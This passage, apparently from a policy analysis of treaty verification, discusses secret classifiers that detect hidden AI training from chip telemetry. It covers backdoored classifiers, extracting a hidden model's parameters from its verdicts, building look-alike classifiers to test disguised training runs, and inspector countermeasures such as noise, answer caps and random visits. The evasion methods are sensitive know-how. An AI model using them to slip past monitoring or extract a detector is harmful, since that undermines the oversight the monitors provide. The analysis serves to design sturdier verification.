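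The division of labour does transfer: the side that knows the secret prepares the equipment, and the other side decides where to use it. A classifier's holder could prepare two classifiers, and a random draw could decide which state each one watches. If the holder had set one threshold low to harass state A, that classifier would be watching state B half the time. The draw wouldn't help against a bias toward flagging a chip that only A owns, because the holder could build that bias into both classifiers.

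### Tests that don't need the parameters

An inspected state can do a good deal without reading the classifier:

| Test | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the state's own permitted work | Frequent false alarms | Rare faults |
| Run the same permitted work on each state's chips | Bias against one state's hardware | Bias against work left out of the comparison |
| Run training that the testers know about | A monitor that no longer notices training | Disguises better than the testers' own |
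| Repeat the classifier's training in a sealed machine | Tampering with the program or random numbers | Doctored recordings |
| Dismantle duplicates chosen at random | Rigged hardware | Tampering the examiners don't recognise |

Tests on permitted work are the most reliable and don't need enormous samples. If a state submits 3,000 independent recordings and gets no alarms, it can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. About 1,000 recordings from each state are enough to tell a 3% false-alarm rate from a 6% one. The recordings must come from separate runs, because neighbouring windows of one run are nearly identical. The parties also need proof that the classifier they tested is the one in use, which a cryptographic commitment can provide. They would also have to limit the number of tests, because the tester learns something about the classifier from each answer.

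No realistic number of tests will find a well-made backdoor trigger. The parties could instead make a backdoor useless by having each rival build the classifier used on the other's chips. A backdoor planted by state A would then be in the classifier that checks B, where A has no use for it. Also, no state would hold the parameters used to check its own chips. State A could still bias its classifier against B, but B could measure that bias by running its own permitted workloads, and the treaty could limit the response to an alarm to an inspection.

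The weakness of this arrangement is that each state's engineers could guess a good deal about the rival's classifier from building their own, since both would look for the same physical signs of training. Third countries would also have little reason to believe an accusation that came from a rival's private program. The arrangement suits two powers that mainly want to satisfy themselves better than it suits a treaty that has to convince everyone else.

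## Do verdicts and inspections give the secret away?

Even if nobody steals a classifier's parameters, the monitored state learns the verdicts, and each verdict reveals something about the parameters. A state can also build a similar classifier from published research without any verdicts. Both problems affect every design that keeps parameters secret, whoever holds them. Inspectors can limit what a state learns, but each limit makes monitoring slower, less accurate or more expensive.

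### How much one verdict reveals

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, enough to rule out half the possibilities. Suppose a state knows everything about the classifier except its alarm threshold, which lies between 0 and 1. It runs a harmless workload that it knows will score 0.5. If there is no alarm, the threshold is higher, so the state tries 0.75 next. Each answer halves the range, and after ten answers the state knows the threshold to about one part in 1,000.

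The trees hold far more information. A forest with 400 trees, 255 tests per tree and 40 bits per test contains about four million bits, so a state that could guess none of them would need at least four million answers to work them all out. A state with a million chips would get that many answers in about two minutes if it received a verdict on every 30-second window from each chip. Reporting only the alarms wouldn't help, because the state would know that silence meant a pass.

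Most verdicts reveal much less than one bit because the state can predict them. If the state is 99% sure that a workload will pass, the verdict reveals only 0.08 bits on average. The state already knows whether its chips were training, so it learns most from the classifier's mistakes. A classifier that never made mistakes would reveal nothing, and its parameters would be useless to an evader. Inspectors therefore mainly need to hide which workloads the classifier gets wrong.

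### What researchers have copied from answers alone

Model extraction means copying a hidden model by sending it inputs and studying the answers. In an early demonstration, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied two decision trees exactly from the online service BigML, using 1,150 and 4,013 queries. The confidence value BigML returned with each answer usually showed which path the input had taken through the tree.

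Confidence values reveal simpler models even faster. A model that just adds up 166 weighted features has 167 unknown numbers, counting the constant. Each confidence value supplies one equation, so 167 confidence values are enough to find them all.

Without confidence values, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries. They did not test this on decision trees, where they expected their method to work badly. Forests are harder still, because each answer gives only the trees' combined vote. *TrEEStealer* (2026) reports that earlier attacks relying on the final prediction can't recover a forest's individual trees, and that many people regard this as a practical defence. Its own attack gets around this by observing which branches the program takes inside a processor's protected memory, which is another reason not to run the classifier in an inspected state's building.

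Explaining a verdict can also reveal the secret. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, made copies of random forests that matched the originals on every possible input. Each answer they received included the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the verdict. The number of queries grew more slowly than the size of the forest, but the data set had only five features, and the worst case gets much harder as features are added. A survey of such attacks, *SoK* (2026), lists an experiment on a small image-recognition network in which ten answers with explanations were as useful as 1,000 bare labels. Inspectors should therefore never tell an accused state how close it came to passing, or what change would have let it pass.

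The newest research on bare labels concerns neural networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, recovered weights with enormous precision, but used far more queries:

| Hidden model | Queries, with labels only | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Linear models (Tramèr and colleagues) | 827 on average | Copy agrees on over 99% of inputs |
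| Neural networks with about 1,000 parameters (Tramèr and colleagues) | 108,200 on average | Copy agrees on over 98% of inputs |
| First layer of a small network (Chen and colleagues) | 21 million | Weights, apart from their signs, correct to about 13 decimal places |
| Second layer of the same network (Chen and colleagues) | 1.8 billion | Weights, apart from their signs, correct to about 12 decimal places |
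| Image-processing layers of LeNet-5, a small classic network (Chen and colleagues) | 2.1 billion | Weights correct to about 10 decimal places |

An evader wouldn't need anything like that precision, so the linear models are the more worrying comparison.

Deeper networks are harder to copy. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that one observation the attack depends on gets exponentially harder to make as layers are added. They partly avoided the problem by working out the missing weights from later layers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) reported in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* that they had copied complete networks using only labels. The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs.

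An inspected state would have a harder task than Ito and colleagues, who could submit any input they liked, knew the network's layout and assumed that it computed its answers very precisely. The state would have to run real work on a real chip, where it can't set 166 features independently and the same job gives slightly different readings each time. Its probing would also set off alarms, each of which could bring inspectors.

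This may not be enough protection. One method that Tramèr and colleagues used to extract a linear model worked about as well when they controlled only the raw inputs as when they controlled the features computed from them. Nobody appears to have tried model extraction on a workload classifier through real chips.

### Building a similar classifier without any verdicts

The physics of training is the same everywhere, and much of the data is public. Rahman and Tajdari released their classifier, Gargiulo and Kulp released their recordings, and Kimpson released his recordings and analysis code. A government could add recordings from its own chips and then test whether its own classifier catches hidden training, without alerting anyone.

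This would work well if all good classifiers made the same mistakes, and Kimpson's comparison suggests they don't. Besides the two forests that he rebuilt from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, which disagreed about prompt reading and the best-hidden training run, he tested two others on the same work. One, which he calls the replica, learned from 300 new recordings that he made to their design on the same chip and probe as his test runs. The other learned from his own earlier runs. The four gave these results:

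| Classifier's training data | Best-hidden run: windows caught | Permitted prompt reading: windows flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary recordings | 0% | 2.4% |
| The same, plus their disguised training runs | 100% | 100% |
| 300 new recordings to the same design (the replica) | 0.6% | 100% |
| Kimpson's own earlier runs | 100% | 4% |

The fourth classifier's 4% makes it look better than it is, because its training data included that prompt reading. The two forests built from Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings agreed on easy cases, flagging all the undisguised training and none of the windows in which the chip was generating answers. They disagreed about the borderline work that matters to an evader.

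The comparison rests on only one hidden run and one prompt-reading run. Kimpson also sampled the current more slowly than Gargiulo and Kulp, and his versions of their forests sorted their own recordings with 91% accuracy, compared with the 97% they reported. Different equipment could therefore explain some of the disagreement.

Still, a state that guesses at a secret classifier takes a serious risk. If it tested a hidden run on the forest built from ordinary recordings, it would see no alarms, while inspectors using the forest built with disguised examples would flag every window. A cautious state could build many classifiers and go ahead only with runs that passed them all. That would take more work and probably slow its training further, and it still wouldn't guarantee that the run would escape detection.

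The same disagreement makes a secret classifier harder to trust. The replica missed nearly all the hidden training and flagged all the permitted prompt reading, even though Kimpson built it in good faith from a published design. Even his best classifier was oversensitive. It gave a score of exactly zero to 98.8% of the permitted windows he used to set its threshold, so the threshold was also zero. Once the program had decided that a window was AI work, a single vote for training among 500 trees was enough to flag it.

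A secret classifier's verdicts are hard to predict partly because classifiers are unreliable. As classifiers improve, they will agree with each other more often, so a homemade copy will predict the secret one better. That loss of secrecy should matter less, because a better classifier makes fewer mistakes to exploit.

Scheduled disclosure gives a state another way to build a close copy. Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, showed that the structure of a finished forest can reveal most of its training data. When every tree had learned from the full data set instead of a random sample, they could reconstruct all of it. If this also works on telemetry features, a state that receives a retired classifier could recover many of the examples behind it. If the holder trained the replacement on the same examples, disclosure would reveal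 much of the new version too. The holder would therefore need fresh recordings for each version, which take chip time and, for large clusters, someone's cooperation.

### Inspections that reveal alarms

Inspectors can reveal a verdict by acting on it, even if they never announce it. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. But if inspectors visit a data centre only after an alarm, the visit reveals the alarm. Opening the sealed store of raw recordings that an agency might keep there would reveal it too.

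Inspectors can obscure which visits follow alarms by also visiting some quiet sites at random. Suppose a state thinks there is an even chance that its test workload has set off an alarm, and inspectors always visit after one. If they never visit quiet sites, the state learns a full bit about the alarm from whether they come. If they also visit 10% of quiet sites, the state still learns 0.76 bits. Visiting half of them cuts this to 0.31 bits, and visiting 90% cuts it to 0.05. A few random visits hide very little, and hiding alarms well requires inspecting most sites most of the time.

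Random visits also have to look like the visits that follow alarms. If inspectors pick 20 chips at random out of a million, the chance that they include the one chip the state was using for its test is 1 in 50,000. So if they do check that chip, the state can tell that they are responding to an alarm. Inspectors would have to examine a whole hall, or at least enough of it that the choice of chips reveals nothing.

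A cheaper arrangement is to visit every site on a fixed timetable and investigate alarms only during those visits. With quarterly visits, the state would learn nothing from the inspectors' arrival, but hidden training might run for up to three months before anyone looked.

### Limits on what the state hears

Delaying verdicts makes it harder for a state to choose each test based on the last verdict. If a state waited a month for each verdict, finding the threshold by repeated halving would take ten months. But a state with many chips could test 1,000 different scores at once, so inspectors also need to release only one combined verdict for a whole site.

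Inspectors should report only whether there was an alarm, not how many there were. If 1,000 chips had scores evenly spaced between 0 and 1, and inspectors reported 380 alarms, the inspected state would know that the threshold was about 0.62. A single yes-or-no answer per site each month would avoid this, but an honest operator would struggle to find out what had gone wrong, and a dishonest one could train for up to a month before receiving a warning.

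The holder could also add noise by reversing some verdicts at random. Each verdict would carry at most 0.53 bits if 10% were reversed, and at most 0.19 bits if 25% were. But a state could repeat a test five times and take the majority answer, which would be right 99% of the time with 10% noise. Noise therefore only increases the number of answers a state needs. The holder would also end up accusing innocent sites and clearing guilty ones.

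It would be better to add noise in only one direction, so that some sites are inspected without an alarm but every alarm still leads to an inspection. Random inspections already do this. Whichever method the holder uses, it should commit in advance to the random numbers as well as the classifier. Otherwise, it could later blame an awkward verdict on noise.

The holder can also cap the number of answers a state receives about each version. The cap then sets how often the classifier needs replacing: the longest safe interval is the cap divided by the number of answers the state receives each month. Nobody has measured a safe cap for a workload classifier. Since 827 answers were enough to copy simple linear models, 200 might be a reasonable starting point. For a state with a million chips in 50 data centres, it would work out like this:

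| Verdicts released | Answers per month | Time until the state has 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| One per chip for every thirty-second window | 86 billion | Immediately |
| One per chip per day | 30 million | The first day |
| One per site per day | 1,500 | 4 days |
| One per site per month | 50 | 4 months |
| One for the whole country per month | 1 | About 17 years |

Quarterly rotation is therefore frequent enough for monthly verdicts on each site. Daily verdicts would need a new classifier every four days, and a holder is unlikely to find new disguises or signals that quickly. Replacing the classifier doesn't fully reset the count, because the new version may closely resemble the old one. A new threshold makes the old one useless to an evader, but the state can still use what it has learned from the trees' mistakes.

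Allies could also share their answers. If ten states each receive 200 answers about the same classifier, they have 2,000 between them. The holder could apply the cap to all the parties together, but each state would then get only 20 answers. It could instead use a different classifier for each state, but that would make it harder to show that the treaty treats everyone equally.

Evidence from a single dispute can exceed the cap. Opening the tests behind one window's verdict would disclose up to 128,000 bits, since there are about 3,200 tests at 40 bits each. A zero-knowledge proof would reveal only the verdict, so it would count as one answer.

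The cap also conflicts with testing for false alarms, which can take 3,000 recordings of permitted workloads. Giving the state a separate verdict on each would use 15 times the cap. The holder could instead report only the total number of alarms, which reveals at most 12 bits. But the recordings would have to be drawn at random, because a state that chose them could space out their scores and work out the threshold from the total.
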